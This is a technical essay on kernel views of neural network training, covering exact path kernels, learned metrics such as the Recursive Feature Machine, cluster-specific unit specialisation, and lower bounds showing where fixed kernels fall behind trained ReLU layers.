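But this function usually isn't symmetric. Suppose |L₁′| is 0.1 and |L₂′| is 0.9 during a stage of training when Θ_t(x₁, x₂) = 1. That stage adds nine times as much to K(x₁, x₂) as to K(x₂, x₁). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel is valid only while the sizes of the derivatives are constant, for example early in training with the hinge loss. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*.

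Defining the model's outputs as the logarithms of its class probabilities does produce constant coefficients and a valid kernel. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative is −1 for that class and 0 for the others throughout training. Bell and colleagues use this to combine all the steps of training into one kernel machine. Examples still lose influence as the network fits them, but the changing factor is now inside the gradients. With two classes and a single score g, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)∇g, which shrinks as the probability p of the correct class approaches 1. This factor appears on both sides of the inner product, which keeps the kernel symmetric.

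The kernel has to compare an input and a class with another input and its correct class, instead of just two inputs. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a closely related formula for the loss itself. Each interval of training has a kernel that compares labelled examples by the gradients of their losses, and every example in a batch of m has the coefficient −1/m. The formula gives the loss on a labelled example, so predicting with it requires trying each possible label.

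### Steps of finite size

Real training takes finite steps, and Bell and colleagues show how to account for them exactly. In one step of gradient descent with learning rate ε, the weights move in a straight line from w_s to w_s − ε Σ Lᵢ′∇f(xᵢ; w_s). The gradients on the training examples stay at their values from the start of the step. The output at x, however, responds to the gradient along the whole line. So the exact change in the output is

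−ε Σᵢ Lᵢ′ G_s(x)·∇f(xᵢ; w_s),

where G_s(x) is the average gradient at x along the line.

In the two-weight model with a = b = 0.5 and ε = 1, a single step takes both weights to 0.875 and increases the slope by 0.516, from 0.25 to 0.766. The gradient from the start of the step gives a predicted increase of only 0.375, while the average gradient gives the exact increase.

The formula treats x and xᵢ differently, so it isn't symmetric. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by attaching a tag to every input. Inputs with the training tag get the starting gradient, and inputs with the test tag get the gradient along the line. The same picture therefore has two feature vectors, one for each tag. Putting inputs and template–weight pairs into one kernel as separate kinds of element worked the same way. The initial output must also be the same for all inputs, so they set the last layer's weights to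 zero at the start.

When the loss's derivative changes during training, the exact result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. Bell and colleagues call this sum an ensemble and leave open when it reduces to a single kernel.

They tested the formula on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to separate three Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. When they approximated each average gradient with 100 points along the line, the kernel sum matched the network's output to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the match was poor when they used only the gradient from the start of each step, as a direct discretisation of the earlier formulas does. They had to average over up to 200 points per step to get a close match.

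The resulting kernel was unlike one a person would choose. Its values didn't follow Euclidean distance, and in most directions they increased with distance from the training data. When Bell and colleagues used it to estimate uncertainty, the estimated uncertainty was lowest far from any training point, a known weakness of neural networks. They also found that some examples near the boundary between classes counted slightly more than others in their class, probably because the network still got them wrong late in training.

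### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Most networks learn from small random batches of examples, often with an optimiser that rescales or accumulates gradients. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, derive versions of Domingos's formula for these methods. Their derivation averages the network's output over the random choice of batches and approximates training by a continuous random process.

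For plain stochastic gradient descent, the average output is the initial output plus the same integral as before, averaged over the random paths. Momentum adds exponentially decaying contributions from earlier gradients. RMSprop and Adam change the inner product so that weights with large recent gradients count less. The error is of order √η for Adam and η for the other methods, where η is the learning rate. The proofs require smooth networks, so they don't cover ReLU. The derivatives of the loss remain inside the integral, as in the original formula, so the problem with the coefficients remains.

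Experiments by Guo and colleagues show how much the tangent kernel changes during training. In one, a network had to separate points on a circle from points inside it. The 100 training points most similar to a given point under the normalised tangent kernel became more likely to share its label as training went on. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, similarities within a class rose during training and similarities between classes fell towards zero. Guo and colleagues nevertheless repeat Domingos's view that gradient descent only selects features from a space fixed by the architecture. That view is hard to reconcile with these results, unless "select" includes changing the similarity of two pictures according to their labels.

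The same kernel also helps explain some failures. After a network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, its gradients formed separate clusters for those digits but not for 5 to 9. Guo and colleagues showed the reason in a small ReLU example with training inputs between 0 and 1.98. One unit became active only above 2, so it never received a gradient, and training could not correct its effect on larger test inputs.

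In a second paper, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) add the corrections of order η. One is a sum over training examples of the inner product of gradients, weighted by the curvature of the loss. They call this weighted product a kernel, but it needn't be positive semidefinite, because the loss can curve downwards in some directions. The other depends on the noise from random batches and on the second derivatives of the network at the test input, and isn't a sum of tangent-kernel values.

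In a test using full-batch gradient descent on a tanh network with eight hidden units, the expansion's error was proportional to η without the curvature correction and to η² with it. For stochastic gradient descent, the results roughly followed the predicted pattern but varied considerably between runs.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a classifier 20 times from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the batches. The outputs varied most with batches of four examples and hardly at all when each batch contained all 800. When the batches are small, a formula for the average output may therefore not describe any individual network very well. Bell and colleagues' formula applies to individual runs because it follows the actual sequence of weights, and its averaged gradients already include the effects of curvature.

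### Why the rewriting comes after training

The exact path kernel can help explain a trained network, for instance by showing how much each training example contributed to a prediction. But computing it requires the weights from every training step. Bell and colleagues save all of them, and to explain one prediction they compute gradients for every training example at every step. Domingos says path kernels overcome the usual storage problem of kernel methods because the weights already hold all the examples in superposition. That is true when one runs the trained network directly, but doing so doesn't use the kernel sum.

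In the wide-network limit, one can calculate the kernel from the architecture alone and then solve for the coefficients without training a network. If the kernel changes during training, one has to run gradient descent first to find the path. In the two-coordinate example, one can't tell which coordinate the final kernel will favour without knowing the labels, even given the architecture, the inputs and the starting weights.

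A kernel taken from a trained network can still be useful for further learning. Guo and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the final gradients of a network that had learned to separate an ellipse from its interior. This SVM's boundary followed the ellipse more closely than the boundary of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. Training on the labels had already shaped those gradients, much as in Duan and colleagues' experiment, where ten labelled pictures were enough for the last layer.

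## One learned metric for all units, or one for each

The path kernel depends on every step of training. Labels can also shape a kernel in a simpler way, through a few adjustable numbers in its formula. Take the Gaussian kernel with one non-negative weight per coordinate,

K_u(x, z) = exp(−Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)²),

and learn the weights u together with the coefficients of the kernel sum. After training, u is a fixed list of numbers and the predictor is an ordinary kernel machine. The data chose its kernel, but every comparison uses the same one. In a SimNet with learned similarity weights, each template has its own list instead.

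With one input coordinate, units that share a weight are all Gaussian bumps of the same width. Giving each unit its own weight lets the layer compute exp(−x²) + exp(−4x²), which no finite sum of equally wide bumps can equal, wherever their centres are.

### Multiple kernel learning

Cohen and colleagues describe the SimNet with learned weights as "Generalized Multiple Kernel Learning". Multiple kernel learning starts from base kernels k₁, …, k_M and learns how to combine them. The classical version learns a weighted sum d₁k₁ + … + d_M k_M with non-negative weights, usually by solving a convex problem. Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues (2009) write in *Efficient and Accurate Lp-Norm Multiple Kernel Learning* that the usual sparse form, which sets many weights to zero, was "hardly observed to outperform trivial baselines" in applications.

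The generalised version comes from Varma and Babu (2009), in *More Generality in Efficient Multiple Kernel Learning*. They allow any combination that varies smoothly with d and remains a kernel. Their main example multiplies one Gaussian kernel per feature, which gives exactly the K_u above. Training minimises

½|w|² + Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + r(d),

where r is a penalty on the kernel's parameters. An inner loop trains an SVM with d held fixed, and an outer loop then takes a gradient step in d. The problem is no longer convex, a price that Varma and Babu think worth paying for a better kernel.

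Varma and Babu tested the method on telling men from women in 252-pixel photographs. With 20 selected pixels, the product kernel classified 93.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.8% for a weighted sum of the same base kernels. The product kernel reached 95.5% with about 70 pixels, and 94.3% with equal weights on all 252. They conclude that learned weights usually give about the same accuracy as equal weights tuned by cross-validation, but require far fewer features.

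So far, all stored points have shared one vector d. Cohen and colleagues give each template its own vector u_l, but then treat the layer as having a single kernel K_θ and a single feature map ψ_θ, and define the output's weight vector as Σ α_l ψ_θ(z_l). If the u_l differ, no such single ψ_θ exists. Their description is correct when all templates share the same weight vector, or when training sets only the exponent p (at most 2), which the whole layer shares.

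The claim is partly true under a looser reading. Adding the n kernels K_{u₁}, …, K_{uₙ}, one for each template's weights, gives a learned sum of kernels, as in the classical method. The layer's sum lies in the function space of this summed kernel, with squared norm at most Σ α_l². This satisfies sense 2 but not sense 1, because each stored point in a kernel machine with the summed kernel contributes bumps of all n widths, whereas a SimNet template contributes only one. For p = 2, kernel learning is not needed, because one fixed kernel already covers every setting of the weights.

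### The Recursive Feature Machine

Weights on coordinates can only stretch or shrink the space along its axes. A symmetric, positive semidefinite matrix M can do so in any direction, through the distance

|x − z|_M = √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)).

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, learn such a matrix with an algorithm they call the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM):

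1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel regression with the kernel exp(−γ|x − z|_M). This means solving a linear system for the coefficients of f(x) = Σ αᵢK_M(x, xᵢ).
3. Compute the gradient ∇f at each training example, and replace M with the average of the matrices ∇f ∇fᵀ.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat a few times.

The matrix in step 3 is the average gradient outer product. Suppose there are two training examples, where the fitted function has gradients (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The outer products are

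[[4, 1], [1, 0.25]] and [[4, −1], [−1, 0.25]],

and their average is [[4, 0], [0, 0.25]]. Under the new metric, a difference of 1 in x₁ counts as a distance of 2, while the same difference in x₂ counts as 0.5. The next fit will therefore vary more easily with x₁ than with x₂. Averaging the gradients themselves would not work as well. The function x₁² has gradients that cancel over symmetric inputs, but their squares do not cancel.

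Many versions raise the matrix to a power before using it. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives ½ as the common choice. In the example, this power would reduce the ratio between the two distances from 4 to 2.

Once M is fixed, the result is a classical kernel machine with the training examples as stored points. It is the same as multiplying every input by M^½ and using the plain Laplace kernel. But Bartlett and Mendelson's bound doesn't cover it, because M depends on the labels.

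The algorithm grew out of a conjecture about neural networks. If W is a layer's weight matrix, with one row per unit, then WᵀW describes how much the layer stretches each direction of its input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that in trained fully connected networks, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The proofs cover only special cases, such as training on a single example from zero first-layer weights. In one application, the matrix indicated that a network trained to detect lipstick relied on people's eyes. Giving everyone the same lips lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points.

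The same 121 tasks, all with tabular data, provide the main evidence for RFM:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| Laplace kernel, M fixed at the identity | 83.76% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

Learning the metric adds 1.6 points, the difference between the top two rows. Most of RFM's lead over the neural network comes from the Laplace kernel itself. RFM took 40 minutes on all the tasks, and the networks took five hours on the same server.

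A constructed example shows a much larger benefit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to the corner of 553 photographs of trucks and aeroplanes. The star was white for one class and black for the other. The first kernel fit classified every training image correctly but only 55.8% of the test images. After a few updates, M emphasised the star's pixels and test accuracy was 100%.

### What later work did with the metric

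In the star task, the label depends on only a few directions of the input. This is a case of a multi-index model, y = g(Ux), where U has few rows and g can be nonlinear. If the fitted f equaled this target, its gradients would all lie in the span of U's rows, and M would give zero weight to directions orthogonal to that span.

The first fit in RFM is usually far from the target, so it isn't obvious that its gradients are useful. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that, for inner product kernels, these gradients already reveal the whole relevant subspace, even though the first fit captures mainly the low-degree part of the target. One update then amplifies the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged.

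Other papers use RFM as a component. *K-Inverse-RFM* modifies it for mathematical tasks with corrupted data. *DANCE* (2026) uses RFM's metric in conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The paper also notes that kernel regression generally trains fast on fewer than 70,000 examples.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies RFM to the activations of AI models, the values their hidden units take. The inputs x are activation vectors, and the labels mark whether a concept is present. The leading eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product serve as the concept's directions. A linear probe, the usual alternative, finds a single direction along which the concept becomes steadily more likely. RFM should do better when the label depends nonlinearly on a direction, or on several directions at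 once. For example, if a concept is present whenever an activation t is above 1 or below −1, a linear function of t cannot separate the cases, but the squared gradients still identify t as relevant.

### Hyper-kernel ridge regression

RFM has no known objective that its updates minimise. Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, study a close relative that does have one. They start from a fixed kernel k on a small number d of coordinates and define

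k_B(x, x′) = k(Bx, Bx′),

where B is a learned matrix that maps the D input coordinates to d new ones. Training minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the squared norm of f, over both B and f. For a fixed B, this is ordinary kernel regression with a norm penalty. The design extends the radial basis function networks with a learned linear map that Poggio and Girosi had proposed, and the metric is again shared, with M = BᵀB.

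Suppose the target is a multi-index model with d* relevant directions, and the kernel has r continuous derivatives. With high probability, for a large enough number m of training examples, the expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

D d* · m^(−θζ), for any ζ below r/(r + d*).

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the target fits the kernel's function space once the right B is known, and equals 1 when the target belongs to that space. The input dimension D appears only as a factor. Without the multi-index structure, the best possible rate for r-smooth functions is m^(−2r/(2r + D)), with D in the exponent.

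For D = 50, d* = 3, r = 3 and θ = 1, the exponent is about ½ with the learned map and 0.107 without it, so halving the error bound takes about 4 and 650 times as many examples, respectively. Huang and colleagues think even their rate is too pessimistic. The conjectured optimum has 2r + d* in the exponent's denominator instead of 2r + 2d*, which would raise the exponent here from ½ to ⅔. They also show that choosing d on a validation set preserves their rate when d* is unknown.

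Unlike Bartlett and Mendelson's bound, this one accounts for the search over kernels. But it applies to the best B, and finding it is a non-convex problem. Huang and colleagues prove only that, under some conditions, their two algorithms converge to critical points. One algorithm solves for the kernel coefficients exactly after each step in B, which makes it fast but prone to getting stuck in poor local minima. The other takes gradient steps in both the coefficients and B, and escaped some of these minima. In simulations with three relevant directions out of 50, allowing 20 directions often worked better than allowing three.

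### Clusters with different predictive directions

A shared metric is a good match for a target with one set of relevant directions. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, ask what happens when the relevant directions differ between regions of the input space. Their data fall into K clusters. An input from cluster c is a Gaussian vector around a mean μ_c, and its label is

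y = g_c(x·v_c) + noise,

where the predictive direction v_c and usually the function g_c depend on the cluster. The learner sees only x and y, not c.

Suppose there are two clusters, and the label depends on x₁ in the first and equally strongly on x₂ in the second. Separate metrics would be diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), up to scale. The average over all the data is diag(½, ½), which gives both coordinates equal weight everywhere. Two inputs from the first cluster that differ only in x₂ have the same label, apart from noise, but the shared metric places them apart.

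The main experiment on individual units uses data with 25 clusters and 60 coordinates. Each cluster has one coordinate that identifies it and another that predicts the label, and the remaining 10 coordinates are irrelevant. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on 500,000 examples. They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth variant, and with two gated units, ReGLU and SwiGLU, which multiply a nonlinear function of one inner product by a second inner product.

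A unit counts as specialised if its weight vector has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane spanned by one cluster's μ_c and v_c. For gated units, both weight vectors must meet this test for the same cluster. The count includes only active units, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance. An ordinary unit's importance is the size of its output weight times the length of its weight vector. A specialised unit also counts as monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation comes from its own cluster.

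| Unit | Active units | Specialised, % of active | Monosemantic, % of specialised | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 0.005 |

Almost no weight vectors passed the test when given random orientations, so the specialisation comes from training. The percentages are hard to compare between networks because the number of active units varies so much. The ReLU network has about 610 specialised units and the GELU network about 335, although the GELU percentage is five times as high. The share of specialised units doesn't track accuracy, since both gated networks have lower shares than the GELU network but smaller errors.

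### Error as the number of clusters grows

Another experiment compared networks with kernel methods for 1, 2, 10 and 50 clusters, in 40 coordinates, with up to 500,000 examples. The predictive directions were random vectors in a 20-dimensional space. With one or two clusters, RFM did about as well as the networks and much better than the plain Laplace kernel. With more clusters, RFM's advantage over the Laplace kernel shrank, and the networks outperformed both. At 50 clusters and 500,000 examples, the networks' errors ranged from 0.031 for ReLU to 0.004 for SwiGLU, with a noise floor of 0.0004. The results were similar when each cluster had three predictive directions.

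Abedsoltan and colleagues also fitted a separate kernel predictor within each true cluster. Given enough data, the networks beat separate Laplace kernels, but they generally only approached the performance of separate RFMs. A separate metric for each cluster therefore closes most of the gap if the clusters are known. This comparison favours the local kernel methods, because the networks had to learn the clusters from the data. In the comparison with a single RFM, the networks had the advantage of more tuning. Abedsoltan and colleagues searched 18 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for each network type and number of clusters, but set the kernel's width by a standard rule and updated M at most three times.

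The trained network can be used to find the clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues used k-means, with the correct number of clusters, to group inputs by how much each hidden ReLU unit contributed to the output. For each group, they built a starting metric from the weights of the contributing units and fitted an RFM from it. These RFMs had lower errors than a single RFM, and nearly as low as those of RFMs fitted using the true clusters. The hidden layer thus contained information about both which cluster an input belonged to and which directions mattered in that cluster. xRFM, a method for tabular data, takes a related approach, splitting the data with a tree and fitting a separate RFM in each leaf.

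WᵀW does not always determine which directions occur in the same unit, even if Radhakrishnan and colleagues' conjecture holds exactly. Take four coordinates, where e₁ and e₂ are the means of two clusters and e₃ and e₄ are their respective predictive directions. A layer with weight vectors e₁ ± e₃ and e₂ ± e₄ pairs each cluster with its own direction, while a layer with e₁ ± e₄ and e₂ ± e₃ pairs each cluster with the other's. Both layers have WᵀW equal to twice the identity matrix, because WᵀW is the sum of the units' outer products and different sets of units can have the same sum.

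### How units come to specialise

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that specialisation occurs early in training in a symmetric version of the problem. The data have K clusters in 2K coordinates, and all the means and predictive directions are mutually perpendicular. The noise has variance 1 in every coordinate, so the clusters overlap. Every cluster uses the cubic function g(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6. The hidden weights of a ReLU network start in random directions with a very small length, the output weights start at zero, and the network trains by gradient flow with unlimited data.

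While the network's output is still close to zero, the units hardly affect one another. Each one turns towards a direction ω whose ReLU output correlates more strongly with the label, positively or negatively. If b_c = ω·μ_c and ρ_c = ω·v_c, this correlation is proportional to

−Σ_c b_c exp(−b_c²/2) ρ_c³.

The cubic term is larger when the predictive weight is concentrated on one cluster. Suppose two clusters have equal values of b_c. Putting all the weight on one of them contributes ρ³, while dividing its squared length equally between them contributes 2(ρ/√2)³, or about 0.71ρ³. The proof shows that any balance between clusters is unstable, so almost every starting direction leads to the plane of a single cluster.

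If the initial weights are small enough, there is a time when all the units are as close to these planes as we like. Each unit's cluster is random and independent of the others, so K ln(K/η) units are enough to cover all K clusters with probability at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and η = 0.01, that is 196 units. The theorem applies while the network's output is still close to zero. It doesn't establish that the units stay specialised later or that the final predictions are accurate.

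Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate when networks specialise at all. They distinguish specialisation from a pattern in which all the units' inputs become more variable along the same feature, much as a shared metric stretches one direction for every comparison. In one of their examples, a three-layer network learns a cubic function of one direction among d. If M of the N units in its second hidden layer specialise, the estimated number of examples is proportional to

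Md + N/M.

Specialising more units raises the first term but lowers the second, because the output becomes easier to form. The best compromise is to specialise M = √(N/d) units. The estimated number of training examples then scales as √(Nd), compared with d³ when no features change. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, that means about 10 specialised units and 1,000 examples instead of a million, up to constants. These are heuristic estimates for networks trained with noise until they reach equilibrium, but experiments with two-layer networks confirmed that the number of specialised units grows as √(N/d).

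### A proved gap, and what it covers

Abedsoltan and colleagues' other theorem compares how many examples networks and kernel methods need. The first K coordinates now identify cluster c without noise, with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. The other K coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, and the label in cluster c is g(x_{K+c}). The function g is the same for every cluster, and it is bounded and nonconstant with limited slope.

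The network is a two-layer ReLU network that minimises the squared error on the training set, subject to a limit on the sum of its squared weights. If its width and this limit grow at suitable polynomial rates, on the order of K⁷ examples are enough for the expected error to go to zero as K grows. The proof relies on pairs of units such as

max(x_{K+c} − t·x_c, 0) − max(x_{K+c} − (t + 1)x_c, 0).

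In cluster c, where x_c = 1, this is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as x_{K+c} goes from t to t + 1. In every other cluster x_c = 0, so the two terms are equal and cancel. Sums of such ramps can therefore approximate g in one cluster without affecting the others. Both units lie in the plane of cluster c, so they are specialised. They can still be active on inputs from any cluster, so the construction needs specialisation but not monosemanticity.

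The first kernel method is kernel regression with a rotationally invariant kernel, whose value doesn't change when both inputs rotate together. The second is the same regression with a shared metric. This metric is the average gradient outer product of the true target, so it has no estimation error. Even then, if the number of examples grows like any fixed power of K, the expected error stays above some positive constant.

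This is because the true matrix is a multiple of the identity on the K predictive coordinates. It removes the coordinates that identify the cluster, or shrinks them if one adds a multiple of the identity, but it weights the predictive coordinates equally, so the kernel remains rotationally invariant within them. For such a kernel, the degree-q part of the problem lies in a space with on the order of K^q dimensions. For K = 50, that is about 22,000 dimensions at degree 3 and 3.1 million at degree 5. A kernel machine trained on K^A examples can use at most K^A directions, so it leaves almost all of the target's degree-q part unlearned when q is greater than A. A bounded function that isn't constant has parts of arbitrarily high degree, so some error always remains.

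The assumption that g is bounded is essential. If g were the cubic function from the specialisation theorem, the target would be Σ_c x_c g(x_{K+c}), a polynomial of degree 4, which a kernel method could learn from polynomially many examples. In the experiment with 50 clusters, 30 of the functions were polynomials of degree 2 or 3 and the other 20 were sines or hyperbolic tangents, so the theorem's mechanism applies to only part of the gap measured there.

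The upper bound for networks also applies only to the best network within the limits. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent finds a specialised network with a small error from polynomially many examples. The number K⁷ is also far from practical. For 50 clusters it is about 8 × 10¹¹, more than a million times as many examples as in the experiments. Abedsoltan and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes that RFM is given the true metric, so it doesn't strictly cover the version that estimates M from data.

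Most importantly, the lower bound applies to one shared metric and not to every single kernel. Separate RFMs in known clusters together form one kernel machine, whose kernel is zero between clusters and uses that cluster's metric within each. In the theorem's own setting, there is even a suitable kernel that needs no training:

K(x, x′) = Σ_c x_c x′_c k(x_{K+c}, x′_{K+c}),

where k is, for example, a Gaussian kernel on single numbers. It splits the task into K separate one-dimensional regressions, which polynomially many examples are enough to solve. To write it down, one has to know in advance which predictive coordinate belongs to which cluster, whereas the network has to learn this from the labels.

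## A trained ReLU layer against every fixed feature map

A bound that holds for every fixed kernel must also hold for kernels tailored to the task, like the one that solves Abedsoltan and colleagues' clustered problem. No single target can provide that bound, because some kernel has that target as a feature. The comparison has to cover many targets at once, all of which a ReLU layer can reach by changing its hidden weights.

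### A union of kernel function spaces

A ReLU layer computes f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(wⱼ·x, 0), where the last coordinate of x is always 1, so that wⱼ includes the unit's offset. Multiplying wⱼ by a positive number and dividing aⱼ by the same number leaves f unchanged. Among these rescalings, the penalty ½Σ(aⱼ² + |wⱼ|²) is smallest when |aⱼ| = |wⱼ| for every unit, and then it equals Σ|aⱼ||wⱼ|. For example, a unit with a = 8 and |w| = 2 contributes 34 to the penalty, but only 16 after rescaling to 4 and 4. A limit on the squared weights is therefore a limit on Σ|aⱼ||wⱼ|. The variation norm of f is the smallest value of this sum over all layers, of any width, that compute f. Bach (2014) studies this norm in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*.

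Now let every hidden weight vector have length 1, and let τ be a probability distribution over such vectors v. With E for the average over τ, a very wide layer with random weights from τ has the kernel

K_τ(x, x′) = E[max(v·x, 0) max(v·x′, 0)].

For uniform τ, K_τ is the arc-cosine kernel, up to a constant. The function space of K_τ contains the functions f(x) = E[p(v) max(v·x, 0)], and the squared norm of f is the smallest E[p(v)²] among all p that produce f.

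Any ReLU layer can be written in this form for a suitable τ. Let B = Σ|aⱼ|, let τ assign wⱼ probability |aⱼ|/B, and let p(wⱼ) = B·sign(aⱼ). The average then equals f, and E[p²] = B², so f has norm at most B in this kernel's space. Conversely, E|p| ≤ √E[p²], so a function of norm B in any of these spaces has variation norm at most B. A function therefore has variation norm at most B exactly when it has norm at most B under K_τ for some τ.

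For example, 3max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0) has B = 4. If τ gives the two units probabilities ¾ and ¼, the norm is 4. If it gives them ½ each, p must be 6 and −2, and the norm rises to √20, or about 4.5. Training a ReLU layer amounts to choosing τ along with the function, much as classical multiple kernel learning chooses the weights of its base kernels. Here, every possible unit has its own base kernel.

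Bach's error bounds show how much this freedom can help. For a target with bounded slope in d dimensions, his bound shrinks like n^(−1/(d+3)) with the number n of examples, up to a logarithmic factor. If the target depends on only s directions, the rate improves to n^(−1/(s+3)). With d = 100 and s = 3, halving the bound then takes 64 times as many examples, rather than about 10³¹ times as many. But these bounds assume one can find the best function of limited variation norm. His method adds one unit at a time, and choosing the best ReLU unit to add is NP-hard. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm with comparable guarantees and left open whether one exists.

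### The price of a single unit

A unit max(w·x, 0) with |w| = 1 has norm at most 1 in the union, because τ can put all its probability on w. If τ is instead fixed and spreads its probability over all directions, p would have to be infinitely high at w and zero elsewhere, which makes E[p²] infinite. Bach points out that a single unit generally lies outside the fixed kernel's function space.

An approximate copy of a unit has a finite norm under this kernel, but the norm becomes very large if the copy has to be accurate. For uniform τ and inputs on a sphere, we can split the unit into polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each nonzero part has a squared norm equal to the number of independent polynomials of that degree on the sphere. In 100 dimensions, these numbers are 1, 100 and 5,049 for degrees 0 to 2, and about 4.4 million for degree 4 (the ReLU has no part of degree 3). Keeping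 everything up to degree 2 gives a squared norm of 5,150 and misses about 2% of the unit's mean squared output. Going up to degree 4 raises the squared norm to about 4.4 million and still misses about 1%.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for much more general features. They draw r features from any fixed distribution, provided the features aren't exponentially large, and combine them with coefficients uᵢ. For standard Gaussian inputs, there is a ReLU unit with a weight vector of length d² that such a sum cannot match to a mean squared error of 1/50 unless

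r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd), for some constant c > 0.

Gradient methods, by contrast, can learn single ReLU units on Gaussian inputs. But the required accuracy is very high. Without an offset, a unit with a weight vector of length d² has a mean squared output of d⁴/2, which is 5 × 10⁷ for d = 100. Yehudai and Shamir also show that wide networks can learn low-degree polynomials using their random initial features, but the required width grows exponentially with the degree.

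### Counting targets instead of features

A kernel built around one unit can fit that unit easily, so a bound that covers all kernels has to average over targets. Let f₁, …, f_N be targets that are orthonormal under a fixed input distribution, meaning that each has mean square 1 and the products fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x) average to zero for i ≠ j. The bound allows any D features, combined with any coefficients.

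The combinations form a space of at most D dimensions. Let e₁, …, e_D be an orthonormal basis for it. The best approximation to fᵢ leaves a mean squared error of

1 − Σⱼ ⟨fᵢ, eⱼ⟩²,

where ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x)g(x). Now add up the subtracted terms over all N targets, starting with a single eⱼ. Since the targets are orthonormal and eⱼ has length 1, Σᵢ ⟨fᵢ, eⱼ⟩² is at most 1 (Bessel's inequality). All D basis functions together therefore contribute at most D, and so

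average squared error ≥ 1 − D/N.

With four targets and one feature, for instance, the feature can equal f₁, which leaves errors of 0, 1, 1 and 1, or (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)/2, which leaves an error of ¾ on each target. The average error is ¾ in both cases.

By the representer theorem, a kernel machine trained on n examples uses at most n directions of its feature space, and the labels don't affect which ones, so D is at most n, or n + 1 with an added offset. The argument makes no assumption about the norm or the method of finding the coefficients. It covers kernels chosen with full knowledge of the input distribution and the list of targets, as long as the kernel is chosen without knowing which target the labels will come from.

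A similar argument limits the norms. Write fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·ψ(x), where ψ is the kernel's feature map, and let cᵢ be the average of fᵢ(x)ψ(x). Then wᵢ·cᵢ = 1, so |cᵢ| is at least 1/|wᵢ|. Bessel's inequality, applied to each coordinate of ψ, shows that Σ|cᵢ|² is at most the average of K(x, x). Hence

Σᵢ 1/|wᵢ|² ≤ average of K(x, x).

This excludes sense 2 for ReLU layers, at least in a strong form. Let x be uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d, and let the targets be √2·cos(2πk·x) for nonzero integer vectors k, taking one from each pair ±k. About R^d of these targets have |k| ≤ R, and each has a variation norm of at most a constant times R². Suppose that, under some bounded kernel, every ReLU unit with a weight vector of length 1 had a norm below a common limit. Then the cosines' squared norms would be at most of order R⁴, and the sum above would be at least of order R^(d−4). For d ≥ 5, this grows without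 limit as R increases, which is impossible. On a finite set of inputs, the argument works only up to some R, and the function space of the identical-or-not kernel from the first section contains every function.

### Three-bit parities on 100 bits

Let the inputs be 100 independent random bits with values ±1, and let each target be the product of three of them. The product of two different targets is again a product of one or more bits, whose average is zero, so the targets are orthonormal. There are

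N = (100 · 99 · 98)/6 = 161,700

of them. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. To bring the average error down to ½, any fixed kernel or feature map needs at least 80,850 features or training examples. An error of 0.1 takes at least 145,530. The bound on features is tight, because a list of D of the products themselves leaves an average error of exactly 1 − D/N.

Only three ReLU units are needed to compute one of these targets. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Then

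x₁x₂x₃ = −1 + max(s + 3, 0) − 2max(s + 1, 0) + 2max(s − 1, 0),

as one can check at s = −3, −1, 1 and 3. Counting the constant as a fourth unit, the variation norm is at most √12 + 4 + 4 + 1, or about 12.5, however many irrelevant bits there are. Under the kernel with uniform hidden weights, K(x, x) is ½ on these inputs, so the inequality for norms gives every three-bit parity a norm of at least 569.

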